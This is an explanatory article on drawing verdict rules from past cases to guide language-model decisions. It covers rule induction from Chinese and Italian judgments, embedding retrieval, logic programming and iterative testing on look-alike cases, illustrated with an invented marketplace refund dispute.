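# Verdict rules drawn from past cases to guide language-model decisions

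## What a verdict rule is and why it is drawn from past cases

A verdict rule is a short general statement, drawn from past cases, of the conditions under which an outcome follows and any exceptions. An example is "Refund the buyer if a video of the fault arrives within 24 hours of delivery." Such a rule can guide a human clerk or a large language model, which is a program that learns from a large amount of text to respond to any text it is given. Researchers have tried these models on warranty claims, written documents' compliance with regulations, and criminal charges.

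A written policy rarely settles every case. If a marketplace's policy only asks buyers to complain "promptly", a model has to decide how soon that is, and may decide differently for two buyers in the same position. The marketplace's staff have probably already decided many such complaints. A rule written from their decisions makes the model more likely to treat new complaints the way staff treated earlier ones. But if those decisions were wrong, the model will repeat the mistake whenever it follows the rule.

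A past case consists of the facts of a matter that someone has already decided and the decision stored with them, called the recorded outcome. Machine-learning papers often call this outcome the label. It may be wrong, and usually nothing in the file shows this. A past case becomes a precedent when someone uses it to guide a new decision, whether or not it binds them. Lawyers use "precedent" more strictly, for a decision on a disputed point of law that later courts have to respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that most court cases create no precedent in this sense, because the parties disagree only about what happened.

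### Five disputes and a rule

Take an invented online marketplace with five past disputes over faulty goods.

| Case | What the buyer did | What the seller had done | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent a video of the fault within 24 hours | – | Buyer won |
| 2 | Sent a video of the fault within 24 hours | – | Buyer won |
| 3 | Sent a video of the fault within 24 hours | Filmed the item working before shipping | Buyer won |
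| 4 | Complained after 20 days | – | Buyer lost |
| 5 | Complained in time | Disclosed the fault before the sale | Buyer lost |

Someone reading these might write:

> If the buyer sends a video of the fault within 24 hours of delivery, refund the buyer, unless the seller disclosed the fault before the sale. A seller's video of the item working before shipping makes no difference.

The condition is the video within 24 hours, the outcome is a refund, and the exception is the disclosed fault. A careful author would also cite cases 1, 2 and 3 in support of the refund and case 5 in support of the exception. Case 4 is the reason for the time limit.

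Writing a general rule from particular cases is called rule induction. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Rule Induction*, defined the task for court judgments. They divide a legal rule into a condition that triggers it, a behaviour that it permits, forbids or requires, and a legal consequence. A model receives between five and ten judgments, each with its facts, procedural history, legal analysis and result. The researchers strip out the citations of statutes, so that the model has to find the rule in the cases and cannot simply recite the code. The cases to which a rule applies are its support, and a rule counts only if its support is a strict majority of the group. For a rule *r* and a group of *M* cases:

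|Supp(*r*)| > *M* / 2

The marketplace rule passes the majority test because it gives a refund in three of the five cases. But only one case supports the exception, and only one supports the sentence about the seller's video, so neither would pass alone. The test suits exceptions poorly because they are rare almost by definition, and Fan and colleagues do exclude rules that allow exceptions from their definition of the task.

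*VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts the statute, charge and prison term in Chinese criminal cases. Each rule it stores has a text that states conditions as well as exceptions, the statute that the text interprets, the precedents behind it, and a confidence score. The score rises when a check on a judgment supports the rule and falls when the check contradicts it.

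Suppose a sixth buyer complains 30 hours after delivery, with a video of the fault, and the parcel sat in a locker for most of that time. Read literally, the rule gives this buyer nothing, but the five cases support that answer much less firmly than the wording suggests. Every successful complaint came within 24 hours and the only late one came after 20 days, so a limit of two days or a week would fit the same outcomes. The cases also do not settle whether the time limit runs from when the courier fills the locker or from when the buyer can open it. A rule overgeneralises when it decides a case that the past cases behind it do not settle. A human adjudicator might instead distinguish case 4, meaning decline to follow it because the locker is a difference that matters.

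### Rules, standards and micro-directives

The 24-hour limit is a rule in the legal sense, and the locker case shows a familiar weakness of rules. A rule fixes the content of the law before anyone acts, for example by requiring people to complain within 24 hours or drive no faster than 55 miles an hour. A standard is more general, such as complaining within a reasonable time or driving with reasonable care, and a judge decides afterward what that required. Anyone can follow a rule without a lawyer, but it will catch some people it should have spared and miss others it should have caught. A judge applying a standard can easily deal with the locker case, but nobody knows beforehand what counts as reasonable, and two judges may disagree about it.

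In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, the law professors Casey and Niblett (2016) thought technology would remove the need to choose between rules and standards. They imagined lawmakers stating only a goal, which machines would translate into a vast catalogue of simple commands covering every possible scenario. When a citizen faced a legal choice, a machine would send the one command for that citizen's situation, called a micro-directive. A micro-directive is as clear as a rule before anyone acts, and it fits the circumstances as a standard does. The locker buyer might get a message on Monday morning saying that the parcel is in the locker and that any video of a fault must be sent by noon on Wednesday.

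The pair applied the idea to private agreements in *Self-Driving Contracts* (2017), which describes contracts in which the parties agree on a broad objective and software fills in the terms as events unfold. They expected arbitration services, insurers and perhaps platforms such as Uber and Airbnb to supply the software. They wrote that no complete contract of this kind existed, though some car insurance already adjusted its price using data from a device in the car.

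A verdict rule is more modest than a micro-directive. It covers a class of cases and guides whoever decides the dispute. It is drawn from past decisions, whereas a micro-directive is drawn from a stated goal. This difference is a good part of its appeal. The managers of a marketplace may never agree on how to weigh buyers' trust against sellers' costs, but still agree that their staff have mostly decided well. If they draw rules from those decisions, they also adopt the staff's aims, including any they would have rejected if someone had stated them.

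Liao and colleagues take the term "micro-directive" from Casey and Niblett but change its meaning. In their system, the "standards" are stored precedents, and the "micro-directives" are general rules that a language model writes from those precedents, which makes them verdict rules.

Courts have used earlier decisions for far longer, though how binding those decisions are varies between legal systems. Common-law judges, such as those in England and the United States, start from case law, and a lower court must follow a higher court's decision on the same facts even if it disagrees. Civil-law judges, in most of Europe and Latin America, start from written codes and traditionally have no such duty, according to a comparison by the US Federal Judicial Center. In many of these countries, a long line of consistent decisions still carries weight.

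China has a mainly civil-law system, but guidance from its Supreme People's Court in July 2020 requires judges to search for similar past cases in several situations, including disputes where the governing principle is unclear. A case is similar if its basic facts, the focus of its dispute or its legal questions resemble those of the pending case (Library of Congress, *China*, 2020). Judges should refer to "Guiding Cases", which the top court selects, and may consider others. The guidance also approved using principles derived from prior cases to fill gaps in legislation (Supreme People's Court Monitor, *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search*, 2020), a practice close to rule induction by hand.

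Since 2024, Chinese courts at all levels have had to search an official case database when hearing a case. They may consider the reasoning of a similar case but may not use it as the legal basis of the judgment, according to the procedures translated by Wininger (2024) in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*. Practice had lagged behind earlier instructions. Xu's *Rethinking China’s Emerging Case Law System* reports that about one case in 13,000 cited a Guiding Case in 2020, although judges also borrow from Guiding Cases without citing them.

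### How past cases reach a language model

A language model works only from what it learned in training and from its prompt, the text it receives for one task. For the locker dispute, the prompt might contain the marketplace's policy, the buyer's and seller's accounts, and an instruction to decide. A large marketplace could have a million past cases and thousands of rules, far too many to include in every prompt. A step called retrieval is therefore needed to select the few that bear on the new case and add them to the prompt.

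Most retrieval relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a program computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow pointing in some direction. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The system computes the similarity of two embeddings by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with the locker complaint at (3, 4) and an earlier complaint about a slow parcel at (4, 3). Both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is (12 + 12) / 25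 = 0.96. A dispute about a stolen password, at (4, −3), has a similarity to the locker complaint of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The system ranks everything in the store by this score and takes the top few.

Two texts with a high score are alike in topic and wording, but not necessarily in law. Case 5 in the marketplace might match case 1 almost word for word except for one sentence about the disclosed fault, which decides the case. Liao and colleagues give the example of theft and embezzlement, which general-purpose embeddings tend to confuse. Their system therefore searches for statutes in two stages. A vector search collects rough candidates, and a language model then reads them and discards the irrelevant ones.

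### Three ways to use the same record

The marketplace could put whole past cases in the prompt. The model would see cases 1 and 4 in full, with their outcomes, and compare them with the locker dispute. This keeps every detail of the chosen cases, but long cases fill the prompt, and the model has to work out which facts mattered. It may also rely on the outcome alone. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested three models on refund, warranty and claim requests that were close calls for one of them. Seeing similar precedents shifted the models' decisions towards the recorded outcomes. In the two models tested for both effects, the precedents' facts shifted decisions in the opposite direction. A system that uses whole cases can repeat a mistaken refusal from the record and deny a valid request.

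With a written rule, a person or model works out once, in advance, what the past cases have in common, and the prompt then needs only a sentence or two. A manager can read the rule, object to it and change it. But any details the rule's author left out are lost, including any hint of why the limit was 24 hours.

The third option is to train the model on the cases, which means adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the recorded outcomes. The cases then take up no room in the prompt. But nobody can look inside the model and read the 24-hour limit, and correcting a mistake it has learned generally takes more training.

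Liao and colleagues combine these uses. They train one model to draft the judgment, first on correct answers and then on pairs of a faulty answer and its correction. This model drafts from the facts and the statutes, without any stored precedents. A second model is given the retrieved precedents and the written rules, and it either passes the draft or sends it back with advice.

*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) keeps both a rule and a case. When a human expert corrects a mistake by a model acting as judge, DeepSeek receives a second prompt to write a reusable general principle and a worked example of the correct judgment. The principle is added to the stored rules if a check finds no conflict with them. Each principle therefore rests on a single case, and Fan and colleagues would not have accepted a rule with that little support from a group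 of five.

It also helps to know where a rule came from. *XAI-LAW* (2026), a logic program for Italian criminal law, learns rules from earlier judgments and adds them to its encoding of the criminal code. When a learned rule applies, the output marks the verdict as referring to previous judgments, so that readers don't mistake the rule for part of the code.

### From record to decision

With written rules, the work runs through six steps.

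1. Write. A person or a model gathers similar past cases and drafts a rule from them, as with the five disputes.
2. Test. They try the draft on other past cases, especially look-alike cases, which have very similar facts and different outcomes. Cases 1 and 5 are such a pair, and a draft without the exception would fail on them.
3. Store. The rule goes into the rule store, the collection from which the system retrieves, together with its exceptions and a list of its supporting cases.
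4. Retrieve. When the locker complaint arrives, the system searches the store and places the closest rules in the prompt.
5. Apply. The model compares the conditions and exceptions with the facts and decides, or hands the case to a person if the rule does not settle it.
6. Revise. Suppose a person grants the locker buyer a refund. The staff might then rewrite the time limit as 24 hours from when the buyer could first collect the parcel. The refund itself enters the record as a sixth past case, and the next draft of the rule will rest partly on it.

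## Writing a rule from a group of similar cases

The marketplace rule came from five disputes that someone had already laid side by side. In *Legal Rule Induction*, which they first posted in May 2025, Fan and colleagues tested how well language models write rules from real court judgments. A model reads each small group of judgments and writes a set of rules in the three-part form described earlier. For a group of Chinese cases about arson and similar dangers to the public, one of the reference rules runs roughly like this:

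- Condition: the offender surrenders voluntarily and confesses truthfully.
- Behaviour: the offender should cooperate with the proceedings.
- Consequence: the court reduces the sentence by 20 to 40%.

In a group of seven cases, a rule passes the majority test if at least four support it. Fan and colleagues took this threshold from frequent pattern mining, which searches large databases for recurring combinations, such as products that shoppers often buy together. The threshold stops a model from turning one odd case into a general rule.

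But the count doesn't distinguish cases the rule doesn't cover from cases it gets wrong. Suppose seven buyers report a fault, and four of them send a video and get a refund. If the other three send no video, they are no evidence against a rule that grants refunds for videos. If they send videos and get no refund, the rule gets three of the seven cases wrong. Support is four in both situations, as long as a case supports a rule only when its outcome fits. Anyone who uses this test for verdict rules should therefore also count the cases that meet the rule's condition but have a different outcome.

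### Building the groups

Fan and colleagues collected over 9 million civil and criminal judgments from China Judgments Online, a public database. Chinese judgments typically cite their legal basis by article number, so a simple text search could find the citations. They grouped together judgments that cited the same articles of law.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, then divided each judgment into its parts and removed the text of the statutes. It also replaced names with labels such as "Defendant A" and legal terms with plain descriptions, so "theft" became "caused property loss to others". It kept age, gender and occupation. In one resulting case, a man who had been drinking set fire to straw in the bedroom of a house he shared and sent the other occupant a video of it. The text also includes his surrender and confession, the court's reasons for leniency, and his sentence of three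 and a half years.

So the models saw the facts, the outcome and the judge's own explanation of which facts mattered. A marketplace that records only the complaint and a yes-or-no decision would give a model much less information, though short reasons from staff or jurors would help.

The researchers also needed reference rules to train and score the models. For training, they gave DeepSeek-R1 the judgments and the statutes and asked for two kinds of rule. Explicit rules restate the cited law in plain words, and they were kept only if they fitted every case in the group. Implicit rules describe what courts do though no statute requires it, and they had to fit more than half of the cases. The discount for surrender is one such rule, and others record unequal treatment, such as harsher sentences for men.

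This left 5,121 groups containing 38,088 judgments, with 4,552 of the groups for training. In a manual check of 100 groups, about 94% of the explicit rules applied to every case, and about 95% of the implicit rules applied to more than half.

For the main test, three law graduate students wrote the reference rules for 216 groups, half civil and half criminal. All three first wrote rules for the same 20 groups, to measure how much their rules overlapped. The measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of rules that both people wrote divided by the number that either wrote. It was 0.87 to 0.90 for explicit rules but only 0.55 to 0.57 for implicit ones. Two people who each write seven rules and share five would score 5/9, or about 0.56.

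Trained readers of the same cases disagreed a lot, so a model that loses marks for an implicit rule in the results below may have found one that another annotator would have accepted.

### Inducing, verifying and inducing again

The simplest method is to give the model the judgments and ask for the rules. A common variation, called chain-of-thought prompting, tells the model to think step by step before it answers. Fan and colleagues also built a loop called SILVER, short for "simply iterative induction and verification":

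1. The model drafts candidate rules from the group.
2. It checks each candidate against the cases and counts how many the rule applies to.
3. The system keeps the candidates that apply to more than half of the cases. If none passes, the loop ends.
4. The model reads the cases again, along with the rules already kept and an instruction not to repeat them, and drafts new candidates. These go back to step 2, until the loop reaches a set number of rounds.

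A model that answers only once often writes down the two or three most obvious rules and stops. The loop helps with this problem, but it doesn't help with rare exceptions. In the five marketplace disputes, it would keep the refund for a prompt video but drop the exception for disclosed faults, so the final refund rule would be too broad.

### More rules or fewer mistakes

Fan and colleagues scored the models on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's rules that match a reference rule. Recall is the share of the reference rules that the model found. If the reference has five rules and a model writes four, three of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

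F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example it is about 67%. A model can't get a high F1 by writing only one safe rule or by writing fifty speculative ones.

The table gives a selection of the results from Fan and colleagues, in percent.

| Model and method | Precision | Recall, explicit rules | Recall, implicit rules | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 71.81 | 55.56 | 27.79 | 55.50 |
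| GPT-4o, step by step | 80.95 | 41.63 | 14.49 | 45.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 61.14 | 73.00 | 37.77 | 60.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SILVER | 62.15 | 88.19 | 43.71 | 66.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked directly | 70.92 | 74.68 | 42.99 | 66.67 |
| Ministral-8B, before training | 44.81 | 48.66 | 21.38 | 41.43 |
| Ministral-8B, after training | 72.47 | 83.31 | 58.00 | 73.18 |

Judging by its scores, GPT-4o wrote about 440 rules for the 216 groups when prompted step by step, down from about 710 when asked directly. The annotators wrote 1,132. With step-by-step prompting, a larger share of GPT-4o's rules were right, but it missed many more of the annotators' rules. Most of the other models shifted in the same direction, and F1 fell for most of them.

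SILVER mainly raised recall. F1 improved for all five models tested, but the method required processing far more text. Precision barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash but dropped from 62.83% to 56.99% for DeepSeek-V3. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 470 more rules with the loop, but only about 205 more correct ones. Since the loop admits only rules that pass its own majority check, many rules evidently passed without matching anything the annotators wrote. Some of these may be true but trivial, and the model may have miscounted in others.

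The better method depends on whether a manager reviews the drafted rules. If a manager reads every draft, high recall is useful because deleting a bad rule is easier than thinking of a missing one. If the drafts go straight into the rule store, precision matters more because a bad rule can cause errors in every later case it matches.

Group size had a similar effect. Given more cases, models generally found more of the reference rules but also wrote more wrong ones. Fan and colleagues think large groups led models to write too many broad or inaccurate rules, while small groups made shared patterns harder to spot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 stayed fairly steady across sizes, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick got noticeably worse.

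All models found explicit rules more easily than implicit ones, partly because explicit rules fit every case in the group. The models also know much Chinese law from training, so removing the statute text can't fully prevent them from recalling it. For a marketplace with its own unwritten habits, the share of implicit rules found is probably the better guide, and every model found fewer than half of these when asked directly.

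### What training added

The largest gains came from training small models on the 4,552 groups. Fan and colleagues used a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters (the numbers a model learns) and leaves the original model unchanged. Training took between four and eight hours per model. Ministral-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, rose from 41.43% to 73.18% F1 and scored higher than every larger model in the test. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 19.21% to 70.96%.

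Before training, for example, the Llama model was given the group of arson cases and wrote three rules, about careless drivers, paying taxes and theft. All three closely follow the sample rules in its instructions, so it seems to have copied them without using the cases. After training, it wrote rules about arson, surrender and compensation for victims.

Even then, the trained model got the penalty wrong. The reference rule sets three to ten years in prison, but the model's rule set up to three years, with three to ten only for serious cases. The man who burned the straw was sentenced to three and a half years. Under the model's rule, he would probably have faced at most three, because the court found that his fire had no severe consequences.

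The comparison with larger models also makes the small ones look somewhat better than they are. The annotators' guidelines were based on the instructions that DeepSeek-R1 followed when it wrote the training rules, so the trained models had seen thousands of rules in the expected format and style, while the large models had only a prompt. The small models likely gained partly by getting better at finding rules, as the arson example suggests, and partly by learning the expected style.

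### How far the scores can be trusted

A language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the rules. It marked a rule as correct if the rule had all three parts, named no crimes or article numbers, and was logically equivalent to a reference rule. People checked its marks on 114 rules and agreed with the final verdict on about 97% of them. The marking seems sound on these samples, though a sensible rule that uses the word "theft" would fail.

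A bigger problem is that Fan and colleagues did not use the rules to predict judgments, which they leave to future work. A rule that matches an expert's wording almost perfectly may still lead to wrong decisions if the small difference concerns the facts of the next case. A clumsy rule may also be good enough for nearly every dispute.

Grouping by cited article also hides the cases that would show where a rule stops applying. Suppose a court considers whether a man who grabbed a bag committed robbery, and convicts him of theft instead. Its judgment will normally cite the article on theft, so the robbery group given to a model won't include it. The court's choice of article keeps most counterexamples out of the group in this way. Adding similar cases with different outcomes would supply them. A marketplace that grouped its disputes by the policy clause that staff relied on would have the same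 problem.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, so current models may well do much better on the same groups. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested models on another kind of rule induction, text games with hidden rules, and found a limited ability to work out the rules that varied from task to task. Models that were better at putting the rules into words also tended to play more efficiently. The rank correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for human players, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree exactly. A model may also succeed by recalling examples it has seen, without working out any rule. A good written rule is therefore some evidence that a model will decide well, but weaker evidence than it would be for a person.

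### Writing a rule from a correction

A marketplace can write a rule before it has several similar cases. When an expert overturns a wrong decision and explains why, the marketplace can base a rule on that explanation.

In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote rules this way for language models that judge chatbots' answers. Three models each decide whether an answer complies with the regulations and whether it amounts to a refusal, and the majority verdict is used. At least two legal experts review a sample of the verdicts on which the models disagree. DeepSeek then uses the experts' comments to write the principles and worked examples described earlier, which the system stores separately.

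In one case, a user asked how public-relations teams use false information to damage someone's reputation. The chatbot declined to give instructions but explained how such campaigns work and how to recognise them. An expert commented that this should not count as a refusal. DeepSeek used the comment to write the principle that an answer is valid if it rejects the harmful request and then gives permissible explanation or defensive advice. The worked example keeps the specific question, the corrected verdict and the reason for it.

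In another case the expert wrote only "Hard to say". The system filed the case in a third store, for borderline matters, without recording a principle or an example. That seems right, because a system that had to produce a rule from every comment would have invented one here, and later judges could not have told that the expert was unsure.

Cui and colleagues then tested the judges on 249 questions that three legal experts had labelled independently. With 50 pieces of feedback, the accuracy of one judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rose from 94.4% to 95.6%. The share of non-compliant answers it caught rose from 59.1% to 81.8%, though the published figures imply that the test contained only 22 such answers. The judge caught 13 of them and raised 5 false alarms without feedback, and caught 18 and raised 7 with it. With all three judges voting, the system caught 21 and raised 2 false alarms.

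These numbers are small, and a different sample of questions could easily have changed them by a few answers. The test also doesn't show whether the principles or the worked examples produced the result, since the judges had both. Still, the judges applied the stored material to new questions, a step missing from the study of Chinese judgments.

The method saves experts time because they only comment on mistakes. *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, from the software company Databricks, describes a commercial assistant that also improves from a small amount of feedback in ordinary language. The risk is that a single comment may be too little to support a broad rule. After one faulty answer about tracing people who misuse someone's portrait, DeepSeek wrote a principle covering all guidance on collecting or tracking personal information. Among other things, it requires a warning that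 generally only lawyers or the authorities can obtain non-public data about others. That may be good policy, but one answer about portraits isn't enough to establish it. When a rule is this broad, the expert should approve its wording as well as the correction.

### Learning rules as logic programs

Both methods so far produce sentences, and a model has to interpret them afresh each time. An older line of research writes rules in a formal language that a computer can execute. This field is called inductive logic programming, and its learning problem has three ingredients:

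- background knowledge *B*, such as articles of a criminal code in formal notation
- a set *S* of candidate rules
- examples *E*, taken from past cases, of what should and should not follow

The program looks for a small set of rules *H* from *S* that, together with *B*, explains *E*. *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, by Law, Russo and Broda, describes methods that can learn exceptions, constraints and preferences this way.

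*XAI-LAW*, a January 2026 paper by four authors at the University of Udine, applies the approach to Italian criminal law. They encoded articles of the criminal code by hand, along with about 22 past judgments for most groups of articles and 70 for the largest. From an encoded judgment about a slap, the program learned that a person who slaps another has done them damage. The rule is unsurprising, but it is exact, anyone can read it, and the program will apply it the same way whenever the same facts come up.

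Some legal terms are too vague for this treatment. Whether an Italian court calls the taking of a handbag robbery or snatch theft can depend on how tightly the victim was holding it. The program tries several levels of tightness, which gives several possible outcomes for one case. A learned rule counts as explaining a past judgment if at least one of those outcomes matches it. This keeps the vagueness visible, but matching one of several outcomes is easier than predicting the judgment outright.

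How much the program learns depends on who supplies the candidate rules. For assault and personal injury, the researchers at one point listed 21 candidates themselves, and the search took a quarter of a second. When they specified only which terms a rule might contain, the program generated 93,996 candidates and needed about nine minutes. For some other articles, the same approach would have run out of memory. For theft and robbery, the researchers supplied just 11 candidates, so the program was mostly choosing from a short list that people wrote.

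The formal notation makes conflicts in the record hard to overlook. In 2022 a court in Bari held that neck pain is merely pain, which rules out a conviction for personal injury. Italy's highest court had classed it as an illness in 2008. Lawyers' principles for resolving such conflicts don't settle this one, because one favours the later ruling and another favours the higher court. *XAI-LAW* marks the contradiction and leaves it for a person to resolve. A language model summarising the two judgments could easily write a fluent sentence that hides the disagreement.

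### Exceptions to exceptions

Logic programs can also keep an exception that appears in only one case. In *Automated inference of rules with exception from past legal cases using ASP*, Athakravi, Law and colleagues (2015) give an example about whether a buyer was deprived of what the contract promised. They start by assuming that the buyer was not.

| Case | Facts | Buyer deprived? |
|---|---|---|
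| 1 | Delivered on time | No |
| 2 | Delivered on time, damaged | Yes |
| 3 | Delivered on time, damaged, repairable, buyer set a deadline for repair, repaired in time | No |
| 4 | Delivered on time, damaged, repairable, buyer set a deadline for repair | To be decided |

The method looks for pairs of cases with different outcomes in which one case has all the facts of the other and some more, and it treats the additional facts as the reason for the difference. The starting assumption has no facts attached, so the facts of case 2 become an exception to it, and the facts that case 3 adds become an exception to that exception. Under the resulting rule, the buyer was not deprived by default. The buyer was deprived if the goods arrived on time but damaged, unless the damage was repairable, the buyer set a deadline and the repair met it. In case 4 the repair did not come in time, so the buyer was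 deprived.

This is better than majority support in one respect, because it keeps exceptions that rest on a single case. But the method also includes irrelevant facts. Both damaged deliveries happened to arrive on time, so punctual delivery became part of the exception. The rule therefore implies that a buyer whose goods arrive damaged and late was not deprived of anything. A lawyer would not write such a rule, and one more past case about a late and damaged delivery would probably have corrected it. The method also assumes that two cases with the same facts never have different outcomes, so it cannot be used on many real records. Athakravi and colleagues tested how long the computation takes, and *XAI-LAW* likewise reports running times but no accuracy on judgments that the program had not learned from.

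The main difficulty with this approach is turning cases into formal facts. The Udine researchers call it a possible bottleneck, and they found ChatGPT unreliable at it. When asked to encode how tightly an object adheres to the victim's body, ChatGPT produced a definition about the thief gaining control of the object. Language models may be more useful for an earlier step, finding which facts tend to matter. In *Argumentation and Judgement Factors*, Ali, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had a model list the factors that decide car and life insurance disputes, and used the list in a dispute-resolution application. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) addresses the rule learning itself with a neural network trained on artificial logic problems to write rules for new tasks without retraining, though the network still needs the facts in formal notation.

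Once the facts are in that form, logic programs have some clear advantages. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of how robots adapt to new situations, compared several rule writers with its own method. Popper, an inductive logic programming system, scored 0.075 lower than that method in new situations. A language model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.235 lower in development runs, and its rules were mostly too narrow. A much larger model might have closed the gap.

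Even large models have trouble with nested exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models correctly answered all 43 questions about straightforward eligibility rules, but that some failed when rules had several conditions and two or more levels of "unless". Updates changed which models failed on which rules. The damaged-goods rule has two such levels, which a logic program evaluates mechanically.

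A marketplace with a million free-text disputes can't encode them all by hand. It could have a language model draft rules from groups of similar cases, add principles drawn from its experts' corrections, and write formal rules only for the few areas where the facts are simple but the exceptions have exceptions of their own, such as deadlines for returns.

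## Testing rules on look-alike cases and revising them

Cases with the same outcome can't show where a rule should stop applying. Three of the five marketplace disputes ended in refunds. "Refund buyers who send a video within 24 hours" fits all three, but so do "Refund buyers who complain within a month" and "Refund everyone". The three cases don't favour any of these rules over the others. A model that picks the first probably does so because it sounds like a sensible policy.

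Refused claims can rule out some of these candidate rules. The best tests are refused claims that closely resemble refunded ones, because they show where the rule must stop applying. If a buyer complained after two years about a worn-out battery and got nothing, that rules out refunding everyone and little else. Case 5 is more useful because the buyer complained in time and still lost, as the seller had disclosed the fault.

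### A first draft from three precedents

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) built the system in *RLJP* around such tests. It predicts the article of law, the charge and the prison term in Chinese criminal cases. They compare it to a student who studies worked examples, takes quizzes and then sits a final exam.

To draft a rule for a charge, a language model reads three precedents in which the court applied the same article and convicted the defendant of the same charge. For a prison term, it reads three with the same article and the same range of sentence. The model lists the factors behind the outcome, such as the kind of offender and victim, the time and place, the act, its consequences and the offender's state of mind. It then writes the rule in first-order logic, a notation for statements about things and their properties. The marketplace's refund rule would look like this:

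∀*x* (Video24(*x*) ∧ ¬Disclosed(*x*) → Refund(*x*))

The symbol ∀*x* means "for every dispute *x*", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "then". In words, if the buyer sent a video within 24 hours and the seller had not disclosed the fault, the buyer gets a refund.

The notation separates the conditions, which makes them easier to revise one at a time. But the rule is still less exact than the logic programs for Italian criminal law, because a language model processes the formula as text and has to decide whether the seller "disclosed" the fault, and its answer could differ between runs.

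### The quiz

Next, the system collects look-alike cases. It computes an embedding of each case's facts. It then pairs each case that has the rule's outcome with the most similar case that has a different outcome, and adds both to the test set.

The system turns each case into a multiple-choice question. A model reads the facts and the rule, picks an outcome and writes down its reasoning. For a refund rule, there are four possible results:

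- a true positive (TP): the model grants a refund that the buyer did get
- a true negative (TN): it refuses a refund that the buyer did not get
- a false positive (FP): it grants a refund where the recorded outcome is a refusal
- a false negative (FN): it refuses where the recorded outcome is a refund

The rule's score is the share of correct answers:

*W* = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

A model then reads the reasoning behind the correct answers to find which parts of the rule to keep, and the reasoning behind the wrong answers to find what to change. It uses both to write a new version.

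The versions form a tree, with each revision attached to the version it came from. After scoring a new version, the system next revises the highest-scoring version in the tree, even if it isn't the newest. It stops when a version reaches a preset score or after a maximum number of rounds.

### A revision with invented numbers

Suppose the marketplace tests its rule on ten refunds and the ten most similar refusals, and wants a score of at least 0.90.

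| Version | Rule | TP | FN | TN | FP | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refund if a video arrives within 24 hours | 9 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.65 |
| B | A, unless the seller disclosed the fault | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.85 |
| C | B, unless the video doesn't show the serial number | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| D | B, unless the video shows another item's serial number | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.95 |

Version A grants six refunds that staff refused. In four of these disputes the seller had disclosed the fault, and in the other two the buyer had filmed a different item. Version B correctly handles the disclosed faults. Version C refuses the two buyers who filmed a different item, but it also refuses five honest buyers who didn't think to film the serial number. Since C scores lower than B, the system goes back to B and revises it again. Version D gets 19 of 20 disputes right, and its only mistake involves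 a buyer whose parcel sat in a locker.

If every revision had to start from the latest version, the model would have had to produce D by revising C. It would have needed to remove a condition it had just added, and it might have added another exception to that condition instead.

The procedure has some weaknesses. B beats C by only three cases, and in a test this small the best score is partly luck. The model also sees the answers to the 20 test disputes before it writes each revision, so a rule can score higher by fitting the peculiarities of those disputes. A marketplace should therefore set aside some look-alike cases for a final check. The published procedure also shows the model B's right and wrong answers a second time without telling it that C failed, so the model might well propose C again.

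Wrong outcomes in the record are harder to deal with. If a clerk mistakenly refused a valid claim, the cases most similar to it will be refunds, so the mistake is very likely to end up in the test set. The model will then try to write an exception that justifies the refusal. Before accepting an exception that only one case supports, someone should read that case.

### How much the testing helped

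Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested the system on CAIL2018, a collection of Chinese criminal cases from a 2018 competition to predict judgments from the facts. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2018) describe the competition in *Overview of CAIL2018*. The version Zhang and Tian's team used has 82,138 cases, 42 charges and ten ranges of prison term. In the final test, a small text classifier called BERT first lists the ten most likely outcomes, and a Llama 3 model then checks the facts against the rule for each.

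The researchers also ran the system with one part removed at a time (an ablation). The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| System | Law article | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.27 | 96.00 | 54.72 |
| Each revision starts from the latest version | 86.58 | 87.91 | 20.81 |
| First drafts only, without optimisation | 85.90 | 83.13 | 39.74 |
| No rules | 18.92 | 82.43 | 28.05 |
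| No list of likely outcomes | 37.25 | 45.64 | 17.45 |

For charges, the untested first drafts raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, and the quizzes and revisions added nearly 13 more. On a second set of 1,698 newer cases, however, the first drafts raised accuracy from 71.08% to 89.70%, and revision added less than seven points. Revision helped on both sets, but it's unclear how much it would help elsewhere.

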